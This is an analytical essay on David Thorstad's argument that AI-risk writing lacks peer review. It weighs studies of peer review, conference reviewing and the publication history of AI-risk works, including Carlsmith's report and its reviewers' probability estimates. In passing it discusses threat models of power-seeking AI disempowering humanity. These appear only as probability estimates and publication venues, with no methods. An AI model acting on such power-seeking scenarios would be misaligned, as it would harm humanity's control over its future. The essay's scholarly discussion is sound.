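# David Thorstad's complaint that arguments for AI risk are not peer reviewed

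## What Thorstad argues

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who works on the ethics of the far future and on bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and information ought to reason. He also writes Reflective Altruism, a blog about effective altruism, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many of them now focus on the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity, and much of their money goes toward addressing it. Thorstad thinks they exaggerate this danger. Among other things, he objects to the fact that much of the influential writing on AI risk never went through peer review, in which an academic journal sends a manuscript to independent, usually anonymous experts and may reject it or require changes based on their reports.

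That writing came out instead as blog posts, podcasts, forum posts and self-published reports from philanthropic foundations. Librarians call most such material grey literature; Thorstad's word is "nonscholarly". Much of the AI debate takes place on the EA Forum, where anyone can post; LessWrong, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found; and the more technical AI Alignment Forum.

Thorstad came to the subject through a research post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In October 2025 he told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, that he took the post in 2020, that effective altruists supplied most of the money for it, and that it involved work on longtermism. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be among our chief moral priorities. He launched the blog from Oxford in December 2022, and *New blog* (Thorstad 2022) gives its aim as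 "positive change both within and outside of the movement". He moved to Vanderbilt the next year. The hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical introduced him in the episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* as both a Vanderbilt professor and an affiliate of the Oxford institute.

Thorstad first called his blog Ineffective Altruism. He explained in *Blog update* (2023) that he dropped the name because readers found it harsher than he had intended. In the same post he said that he is not an effective altruist, though he accepts or leans towards much of the philosophy that many effective altruists hold, including consequentialism and maximising expected value. He disagrees with some of their conclusions and with their methods.

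### Money, citations and authority

Thorstad makes the complaint about peer review in a series of posts on "epistemics", the movement's word for the practices that shape what a community knows and believes. In the opening post, from April 2023, he says he is previewing topics rather than defending claims in full.

Thorstad starts with the billions of dollars in pledged funding that effective altruists had, and lists some of what it bought: research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, $100,000 in prizes for papers at a single conference symposium, and $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI. He argues that spending on this scale lends prestige to ideas that developed on blogs and draws researchers to the funders' topics. It also biases published opinion towards what funders already believe, sometimes unintentionally, because funders look for work that resonates with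 them. A peer-reviewed paper can have the same bias if the same donors paid for it. Thorstad disclosed to Haimes that he has had grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement, and holds one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Silicon Valley.

Thorstad says that nonscholarly writing cites fewer sources than academic work does, and that the sources it cites are often nonscholarly too. Suppose one author posts a guess about when AI will overtake humans, a second cites the guess, and a third cites them both. A reader would find three sources that all rely on the same guess. Thorstad worries that citation patterns like this could create "a false sense of consensus", but he raises this as a question and doesn't count citations. He adds that many of the movement's canonical texts are by young authors who lack an advanced degree in the field and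 have published little in scholarly venues.

Thorstad's example of misplaced authority is Yudkowsky, who has argued that humanity has already lost its struggle with AI and should try to die with dignity. Thorstad points to Yudkowsky's record of failed bold predictions and asks whether he or his claim deserves the respect that effective altruists show. Too much trust in famous figures, he says, lets weak claims pass unchallenged, and people eventually start citing those figures' opinions as support. In the seventh post in the series, he returns to legitimate authority within the movement.

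### What a referee can do that a commenter cannot

The post on peer review followed in June 2023. Thorstad acknowledges that he was not the first to make the complaint, and he opens with a passage from "Doing EA Better", a long critique posted anonymously that January by about ten people, most of them working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page lists the critique with 384 comments. The passage criticises the effective altruism movement for favouring unrefereed work, "often shallow-dive blogposts", by prominent members with little relevant expertise. "Doing EA Better" is somewhat more flexible than Thorstad, since it accepts peer review "or genuinely equivalent processes".

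Thorstad discusses effective altruist research as a whole, but he uses AI to illustrate what goes wrong. He describes six features of scholarly review and considers the movement's writing in light of each one.

| Scholarly review, in Thorstad's account | Effective altruist writing, in his account |
|---|---|
| Authors submit to a reputable, independent scholarly publisher. | Authors mostly use blogs, podcasts and forums, typically devoted to one cause and often biased towards the movement's mainstream views. |
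| Experts review the manuscript before publication. | Comments come afterwards, too late to keep weak work out or to reshape it. |
| Reviewers are leading specialists, typically with a doctorate and a record of publishing on the subject. | Anyone can comment, and few commenters have spent years on the topic. Reviewers whom foundations choose often have similar gaps, to a lesser extent. |
| Authors do not learn who reviewed them. In many fields reviewers do not learn who the author is either. | Foundations that commission reviews tend to give the author the reviewers' names, and may post the reviews online. |
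| Typically at least two reviewers report to the editors, and requests for revision are the norm. | Reviewers rarely have the authority to block a text or require changes. |
| Review runs over several rounds until the editors accept or reject. | The decision to publish has, in effect, usually come before any review. |

Thorstad's argument depends mostly on two features of peer review: reviewers are anonymous, and they can reject a paper. A named reviewer whom a foundation pays has a reason to go easy on the author and the foundation, and a stronger one if the review will appear online, where most of its readers will be committed effective altruists. A reviewer who can neither reject the work nor demand changes can only give an opinion.

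Effective altruists can answer that they circulate drafts and collect comments before they post. Thorstad grants this and calls it a good thing, but he replies that academics also collect comments, at conferences and from colleagues, and then submit the paper for peer review. His reply shows that informal comment leaves out peer review. As evidence of how much peer review adds, he relies on a survey of researchers and two studies of how well reviewers' scores predict citations.

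In a more recent forum comment, Thorstad says he leaves his personal probabilities out of journal papers, though effective altruists habitually state theirs for whatever claim they are discussing. Referees would object that the paper's arguments had not supported the number and would make him delete it. A flat statement that AI has a ten per cent chance of ending humanity would pass easily on a forum, but a referee would strike it out. Readers would then lose a plain statement of how likely the author thinks that outcome is.

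Thorstad writes that scholars first notice growing certainty, among people who often lack scholarly credentials, that artificial agents have "a sizable chance of soon murdering us all". They also find claims about their own fields that they can quickly tell are wrong, so they stop reading. Thorstad cites no survey to support this account, but says that almost any faculty member at a leading university would confirm it.

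### The Conjecture dispute

Conjecture is the only research group he examines at length. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London start-up in late 2021 to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Thorstad takes the case against it from *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 forum post whose anonymous authors included a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience. They judged that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than that for a full conference paper. They advised the company to develop theories that experiments could test and to review its work internally before release.

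Thorstad calls this a very minimal demand, far below journal standards. Conjecture called the document "a hit piece" and declined to answer its main points in detail. Thorstad notes that the company neither disputed the account of how it published nor said it would adopt serious peer review.

Conjecture is an awkward example for Thorstad to use. He presents it as an organisation that effective altruists sponsor, but most of the roughly $10 million it raised in 2022 was commercial investment. One defender replied under the critique that the company had labelled many of its posts preliminary, and that releasing work early lets others criticise it sooner. The same defender said Conjecture's notes on sparse coding, a technique for finding interpretable parts inside a neural network, had led several independent researchers to change direction.

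The critique of Conjecture that Thorstad relies on is itself an anonymous, unrefereed forum post. If he is right to rely on it, forum criticism can find real faults in research. His concern is that, unlike peer review, it could not make Conjecture fix them.

In his 2025 interview with Haimes, Thorstad made the complaint more specific to AI. He said people kept asking him why he had not answered particular arguments, and sent him forum posts, blog posts and Discord chats. He wanted to see refereed papers, but said that papers of any kind would be a start. He had written only two papers on AI risk himself, one on the singularity hypothesis (that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human) and one on the argument that AI systems would seek power. He said these were the only two areas where the arguments had developed far enough for a high-level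 response.

He was harder on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. He thought its writers could have done better, and that they had used a story to present research that in many cases had not been done. In his view, it is easy to persuade people online, and a writer who does so without getting them to think the issue through should be very sure of being right, because nobody will catch a mistake.

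In the interview, Thorstad mixes the complaint that informal writing is more likely to be wrong with the complaint that it gives critics nothing definite to answer. The second complaint would apply even to a sound argument if it existed only in a chat log.

### Extraordinary claims

*Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, the sixth post in the series (October 2023), examines the content of the claims rather than where they are published. Thorstad lists claims that most observers find extraordinary: that humanity faces very high existential risk now, that this risk may soon drop by many orders of magnitude, and that AI and the world economy will grow extremely fast. He argues that such claims start out improbable, so ordinary evidence cannot make them probable.

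Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is twenty times likelier if a claim is true raises a probability of one in a thousand to about 2 per cent. The same evidence raises a probability of one in five to above 80 per cent. Much therefore depends on the starting probability, and effective altruists do not share Thorstad's. He addressed this disagreement in a December 2025 post, arguing that strong claims about the far future start with tiny probabilities and keep them until someone argues for higher ones.

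In 2023 Thorstad works through two cases, neither of them about AI. In the first, the economist Robin Hanson dismissed error and hallucination as explanations for UFO sightings in a few lines, then put substantial weight on the idea that secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, are behind some of them. In the second, Yudkowsky held that bad monetary policy at the Bank of Japan had cost the country trillions of dollars, and cited the growth that followed a change of policy in 2013. Thorstad cites Matthew Barnett in reply, who found that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the global recession, and saw no clear change of trend afterwards. Scott Sumner, the economics blogger Yudkowsky had relied on, thought the old policy was mistaken but the figure of trillions was too high.

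The Japanese case is a fair reason to be wary of taking Yudkowsky's word on monetary policy, and perhaps on other things, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments for AI risk are good. Thorstad closes by inviting readers to apply the same test to the movement's claims about existential risk and AI, and says that if extraordinary evidence exists, he would like to see it.

### The argument in steps

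Thorstad nowhere sets out his case in numbered form. Assembled from the posts of April and June 2023, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Much of the central writing by effective altruists, including their writing on AI risk, appears without review by independent experts who could reject it or require changes.
2. Review of that kind tends to pick out better manuscripts and to improve them.
3. Comments, informal feedback and commissioned reviews do not do the same job.
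4. So this writing is, on average, less reliable than refereed scholarship.
5. Most readers cannot check the work for themselves and have to go by signs of quality.
6. So they should defer to it less than to refereed scholarship, and less than many effective altruists now do.

The opening premise is purely descriptive. Thorstad asserts it from familiarity with the movement, without counting which texts were published where. He argues at length that the substitutes for peer review fall short, and the contrast between the two systems is the best part of his case. He also argues that peer review works, though he relies on other people's studies. He states without argument that most readers cannot verify a scholarly article, and few would dispute it.

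The claim about reliability is the weak step in the argument. Even if peer review improved every paper that went through it, a particular body of unrefereed work could still be good if its authors were unusually careful or its online critics unusually sharp. Thorstad assumes that neither makes up for the lack of peer review, and he never compares refereed and unrefereed work on the same question. The conclusion about deference is also firmer here than in his text, where he says that outsiders "might be forgiven for asking" whether traditional scholarship deserves more deference than untrained authors writing in less reliable formats.

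Deference means believing a claim because of who made it or where it appeared. Readers can instead assess the argument by checking its premises and whether the conclusion follows, and those who can do that competently learn little more from the name of the journal. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as power, can be assessed this way. A bare estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century is much harder to assess, because it depends on dozens of the author's judgements that readers cannot see. Thorstad's complaint is strongest against such estimates. He does not treat a text's venue as a refutation of what it says, and he wrote several blog posts about the contents of Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy on power-seeking AI.

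He holds his own posts to the same standard. He spends perhaps four hours on a post, nobody vets it, and he is not among the foremost experts on its subject. His papers are on subjects where he is among the foremost experts, and each takes him perhaps four months and is reviewed intensively by referees. He says that readers who want to appreciate peer review would do best to stop reading his blog and turn to the academic papers on it. He praises the refereed work that some effective altruists have published and hopes for more. He also told Haimes that the movement is uniquely interested in hearing from people who think it is wrong. By his own standard, the June post deserves little deference, and its claim that peer review works needs better support than his word.

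## What studies of peer review show

Thorstad supports his claim that peer review works with a survey of researchers, a study of grant applications and a study of submissions to economics journals. In the survey, 93 per cent of researchers disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and 85 per cent agreed that it greatly helps scientific communication. This approval is weak evidence, because these researchers have built their careers on the system. Their answers about their own papers are better evidence, because authors usually know whether a referee caught a mistake. Eighty-nine per cent said peer review had improved their last published paper, partly by correcting scientific errors.

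The grant study is better evidence. Two economists followed 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared the score that a review panel gave each application with what the research went on to produce. They adjusted for field, year, publication record, earlier grants, experience and institution, to test whether reviewers added anything to the information in an applicant's CV. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 22 per cent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 per cent of their year.

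Even so, a score is a poor guide to how any single grant will turn out. The median grant led to 116 citations and the mean was 291, so a few very successful grants can easily hide a 15 per cent difference. When other researchers reanalysed the data, keeping only applications scored in the top 20 percentiles, the scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. Better scores also weren't associated with fewer papers in the least-cited fifth, although keeping out weak work is much of what Thorstad wants from referees. However, the panels had already rejected the weakest applications, and the economists didn't include those in their study.

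The economics study covers papers submitted to four leading journals. Papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations. The study is closer to Thorstad's subject because the referees were reading finished papers.

Both studies use citations to measure quality, but researchers cite a paper because they rely on it, because everyone else cites it, or because they think it is wrong. Every paper and grant in these studies also went through review, so neither study can show how work that skipped review would have compared.

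### Two committees, one paper

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which referee full papers much as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, has run two experiments in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the 2014 programme chairs, ran the first on about a tenth of that year's submissions. The 2021 chairs repeated it on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

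| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two verdicts | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the 2021 committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been about 77 per cent, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. The 2021 chairs also surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled the papers on which the committees disagreed, and 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way.

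Some splits are more worrying because one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The conference ultimately rejected four papers for what it considered fatal flaws, although one committee had accepted them. In an ordinary year, only one committee reviews each paper, so whether such a paper is accepted depends on who happens to review it.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 data to find out where the disagreement came from. They split each reviewer's score into three parts:

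score = quality that reviewers agree on + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance in scores was 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for how generous or harsh each reviewer was, and 1.27 for personal opinion. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, about half of the remaining variation was therefore personal opinion. The study also compared the scores with how often other researchers cited the papers over the next seven years. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

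They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, a correlation of 0.22 is only weak evidence that they could identify poor papers well. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the NIH study, in which scores were most informative among the very best applications. Grant panels and conference reviewers do different jobs, and the accepted NeurIPS papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. These two studies are not enough to establish whether referees are better at judging strong or weak work.

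### Errors that reviewers miss

A more direct test is to put known errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. They sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference.

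The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, meaning the trial did not allocate patients to treatments fairly. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject them. The more favourable reviewers also found fewer errors overall.

Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each reviewer had a 29 per cent chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, two would together catch about half of the errors and three would catch about 64 per cent. Real reviewers would catch fewer, because some errors are harder to see and reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

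Expertise may matter less for some parts of peer review than Thorstad supposes. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested whether reviewers could tell which of nine important items were properly reported in each of 119 manuscripts on clinical trials. Beginners who had never reviewed a trial, but had an online checklist and a training module, got an average of 6.39 items right, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual process. However, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, judged that emails reminding reviewers to use checklists probably make little or no difference.

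A referee who finds only three of nine major errors is still useful. Forum commenters might find more, since there can be dozens of them, or fewer, since nobody has asked them to read closely. Schroter and colleagues tested only journal reviewers, so their study doesn't show which.

### Preprints and their published versions

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it. Researchers can compare preprints with the versions that journals later publish to estimate how much the papers improved.

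Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, scored biomedical papers on how fully they reported their methods and results. In 56 papers compared with their own preprints, the journal version scored 4.7 percentage points higher on average, although 27 per cent of the papers scored lower. The average gain fell to 3.3 points without conflict-of-interest statements, which journals typically require at submission.

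They also compared 76 preprints with 76 unrelated journal articles and found a small gap of 5 points. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the comparison Thorstad's argument requires. But the points measure quality of reporting, and a paper can report everything it should and still be wrong.

Conclusions seldom change much either. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2 per cent of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2 per cent of those on other subjects. Only one paper contradicted its preprint. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* found that more than half of 119 trials differed substantially between versions, for example in the outcomes reported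 or the subgroups analysed, but the conclusion changed in only two. *An evaluation of the preprints*, on research from the 2022 mpox outbreak, found three changes that reversed a conclusion, and rated the quality of both versions as generally low.

These matched comparisons give defenders of unrefereed work some support, but only limited support. Every preprint in them was later published in a journal, so they leave out work that referees kept from being published. Many authors also expected peer review and may have written more carefully because of it. A blogger who never plans to submit to a journal doesn't have that reason to be careful.

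### Reviewing in 2026

A technical paper on AI safety would normally be submitted to a machine learning conference, and those conferences are under strain. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people. Verma adds that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing across academia. Many of them are not the leading specialists Thorstad has in mind.

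Growth need not make decisions more arbitrary. NeurIPS submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and Beygelzimer and colleagues saw no increase in inconsistency. Language models are a newer complication. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an industry estimate, which was not peer reviewed, that AI wrote about 21 per cent of the official reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in full. ICML, another major machine learning conference, set a policy on reviewers' use of language models for 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites a post about violations that ICML published in March.

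Papers at these conferences typically get three or four reviews, according to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026). If each ICLR paper had three and the AI-written reviews were distributed at random, about half of the papers would have had at least one AI-written review, and about one in a hundred would have had only AI-written reviews. The rest would have had a human reviewer, though perhaps only one. A language model may also spot errors that a tired volunteer would miss. But readers can no longer assume that several independent experts read an accepted paper, and Thorstad's case for trusting such papers depends on that assumption.

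### What "unrefereed" tells a reader

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader can infer from whether a paper was accepted, rejected or never submitted. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers are sound, and referees accept 50 per cent of the sound papers and 20 per cent of the unsound ones. They then accept 150 sound papers and 140 unsound ones, so an accepted paper has about a 52 per cent chance of being sound. Of the 710 rejected papers, 150 are sound, or about 21 per cent. If a paper is never submitted, referees don't judge it, so its chance stays at 30 per cent.

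An unrefereed paper has not necessarily been rejected, although a reader who finds it on a forum usually can't tell whether a journal has turned it down. The author's reason for not submitting it also matters. Suppose authors can partly tell which of their papers are weak, and submit 200 of the 300 sound ones but only 350 of the 700 unsound ones. Of the 450 they hold back, 100 are sound, or about 22 per cent, so holding a paper back is almost as bad a sign as rejection. But if an author posts everything on a forum out of habit, the failure to submit a paper is not evidence that it is weak.

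The share of papers that are sound before review matters at least as much as the refereeing. If half of a group's papers were sound, its unrefereed work would be about as reliable as the accepted papers in the example. Acceptance would raise a paper's chance of being sound to no more than about 22 per cent if only a tenth were. Thorstad needs some idea of how good writing on AI risk is before review to conclude that it is less reliable than refereed scholarship, and none of these studies measures that.

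### Arguments and forecasts

Almost all of this evidence comes from medicine, biology, economics and machine learning. Much of the writing on AI risk consists of philosophical arguments and of forecasts about technology that does not exist yet.

Referees can notice that a step in an argument doesn't follow, that a key word changes meaning halfway through, or that somebody published the main objection years ago. The closest evidence is from NeurIPS in 2021, where some committees caught incorrect proofs and earlier work that had been overlooked. Testing referees by planting errors would be much harder with a philosophy paper than with a clinical trial, because philosophers often disagree about whether an inference is an error at all. If opinion accounts for half of the variation in referees' scores in a field that can run experiments, it probably accounts for at least as much in philosophy.

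A forecast is even harder to referee. Referees can ask whether the data support the trend and whether the author has stated the assumptions, and they can object to an unsupported number. But they cannot check the outcome, so a referee who finds a date for human-level AI plausible is making another forecast. Citations would be an especially bad measure of success here, since people who think a date is absurd will cite it too.

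Referees may also share a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly and both choose badly. Philosophers who all found the idea of an AI takeover silly might keep rejecting good papers on it, and forum readers who all feared a takeover might keep praising bad ones. Using referees from outside the effective altruism movement, as Thorstad recommends, guards against the forum readers' mistake but not the philosophers'. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers are bound to make errors, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because then no one kind of paper is always rejected. An author with a good but unpopular argument can try another journal, where the referee may have different prejudices.

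## Where the main AI risk arguments were published

Ten of the best-known works on AI risk give a rough test of Thorstad's claim that much of the central writing never passed peer review.

The philosopher David Chalmers and Eliezer Yudkowsky each wrote about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined instrumental convergence in an article and covered intelligence explosions two years later in his book *Superintelligence*. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, and later Alexander Turner and colleagues, tried to show mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would transform the world, and Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that it would end in catastrophe. Thorstad criticised the scenario *AI 2027* in his podcast interview. The most recent work, by METR, an independent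 group that evaluates AI models, concerns how far AI is speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic.

| Work | Year | Venue | Review | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, "The Singularity" | 2010 | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Refereed journal | The journal ran a special issue on the subject in 2012 |
| Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will" | 2012 | *Minds and Machines* | Refereed journal | Became a standard source for instrumental convergence |
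| Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" | 2013 | Technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded | No independent referee | No refereed version |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Oxford University Press | Academic press | Thorstad answered its growth argument in a journal |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares, "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" | 2015 | MIRI website | No independent referee at release | Workshop paper at an AI conference in 2016 |
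| Cotra, "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" | 2020 | AI Alignment Forum | No independent referee | No refereed version |
| Carlsmith, "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" | 2021 | Public Google document, for Open Philanthropy | Solicited reviews, with no power to reject | Preprint in 2022, book chapter in 2025 |
| Turner and colleagues, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" | 2021 | NeurIPS | Refereed conference | Other researchers extended the theorem |
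| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Its own website | No independent referee | Spread widely on social media |
| METR, assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | 2026 | METR website | No independent referee | Too recent to have one |

Six of the ten works were published without an independent referee who could have rejected them. The ten are prominent works rather than a random sample, so the proportion means little. By 2012, refereed journals had published versions of both the idea that AI might improve itself explosively and the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. The four works that mainly produce an estimate (Cotra's, Carlsmith's, *AI 2027* and METR's) all came out unrefereed. Thorstad's description fits the forecasts well and the philosophical arguments much less well.

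### The Carlsmith report

Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, put his report online in April 2021 and asked for feedback. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith 2021), he announced it as his own rough and unstable view, not the organisation's. He broke the danger into six steps, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them:

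0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary on the EA Forum.

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft and published twelve, two of them anonymous. An academic economist also wrote one but declined to make it public. Four of the named reviewers were philosophers: Thorstad, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Others came from AI safety, including Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the last two of whom later helped write *AI 2027*. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the report to 21 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

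| Step, with probabilities in per cent | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems that plan become feasible by 2070 | 65 | 75 | 77 | 80 |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40 | 0.1 | 75 | 58 |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65 | 30 | 90 | 25 |
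| This grows until humanity loses power altogether | 40 | 0.5 | 95 | 5 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 98 | 98 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 0.00002 | 65 | 1 |

Kokotajlo's overall probability is higher than the product of his six probabilities, which is about 44 per cent. Like Soares, he worried that splitting a story into stages and multiplying their probabilities makes a likely outcome look unlikely.

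Across the twelve reviews, the overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002 per cent to Soares's more than 77 per cent, which is nearly four million times higher. The median was about 3 per cent. Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible and that losing power to them would be a catastrophe. But his probability that alignment would be difficult was 400 times lower than Carlsmith's, and his probability of full disempowerment was 80 times lower. These two differences account for most of the gap between their overall estimates.

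In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to say whether the report was clear, reasonable and convincing, and to give rough probabilities, which it preferred to words like "plausible". It did not ask them whether it should publish the report. Short answers were fine. Carlsmith would see the answers by default, so that he could improve the next version, but reviewers could email private remarks to the person running the exercise. They could also email or call Carlsmith while reading.

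Ben Garfinkel, answering the form, called Carlsmith's report much clearer than almost all other writing on misaligned AI, but found its treatment of instrumental convergence the least convincing part. Thorstad also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) objected that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other advanced AI systems, which would keep it in check much as competition restrains Amazon or China. In a reply below the objection, Carlsmith wrote that humans also compete with each other, yet chimpanzees are still powerless against them. He thought what matters is whether humans and the tools they control can stay competitive.

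Aschenbrenner's review is dated about four months after Carlsmith's report became public. Carlsmith decided for himself how far to change his mind, whereas a journal editor would have decided before publication whether his replies to reviewers were good enough. He said the superforecasters had moved him only somewhat, partly because he did not find their written arguments very persuasive. Thorstad has since said that some of the academic reviews Open Philanthropy commissioned for its reports were unenthusiastic, and that the reviews were not always acted on.

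Thorstad also expects named reviewers to soften their criticism. These reviews do contain plenty of praise, but Thorstad, writing under his own name, put the risk more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith did. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares 2021), agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent and called that number "much too low". Thorstad does recall, though, that for a while the top comment about the reviews on LessWrong made fun of his estimate. It is also impossible to know what other reviewers left out.

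The exercise showed readers how far competent people disagreed, which journals usually don't do. If Carlsmith had had only two referees, they might have been Thorstad and Wallace, who thought the risk was 2 per cent, or Soares and Kokotajlo. Either pair would have given an editor a badly distorted idea of expert opinion.

A shorter version of the 2021 report came out in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The argument barely changed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) takes the six steps directly from the chapter and describes the 2021 version as slightly expanded. Anyone who dismissed the report in 2021 because it was unrefereed would have had to take nearly the same reasoning more seriously in 2025. Good editors often help to publish arguments they think are wrong, as Thorstad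 did here, so the chapter is evidence that the argument deserves discussion, but not that its conclusion is true.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's assessment concerns research inside a company, and outsiders often cannot see the evidence about such research. For example, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring.

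Neither a reader nor a journal referee with only the public text can check such evidence. Thorstad's advice to look for refereed work is little help here because the evidence is secret. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR, which had seen some of it through other work with the company.

METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how people inside the company used its models. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR published this unfavourable verdict even though it needs Anthropic's cooperation to get the data, which gave it much the same reason to be gentle that Thorstad sees in paid reviewers.

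METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of the report. METR's reviewers could publicly call the argument weak, but they could not reject the report the way a journal can reject a paper.

### Thorstad on the singularity

Thorstad's papers are mostly replies to the refereed and academic-press works in the table. He told Into AI Safety that around 2021 he chose to write about the singularity hypothesis, although its popularity was fading, because Chalmers and Bostrom had both defended it and he considers them excellent philosophers. *Philosophical Studies* accepted the resulting paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024), in March 2024 after peer review.

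Thorstad criticises the assumed rate of growth in intelligence. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 per cent a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. In the model that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A well-known 1960 model of world population followed a similar curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

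Besides arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, Thorstad gives four reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so it took vastly more labour and money.
- One slow component can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the algorithm gets only ten times faster.
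- Chips run into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms.
- Exponential growth in computing power has often bought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

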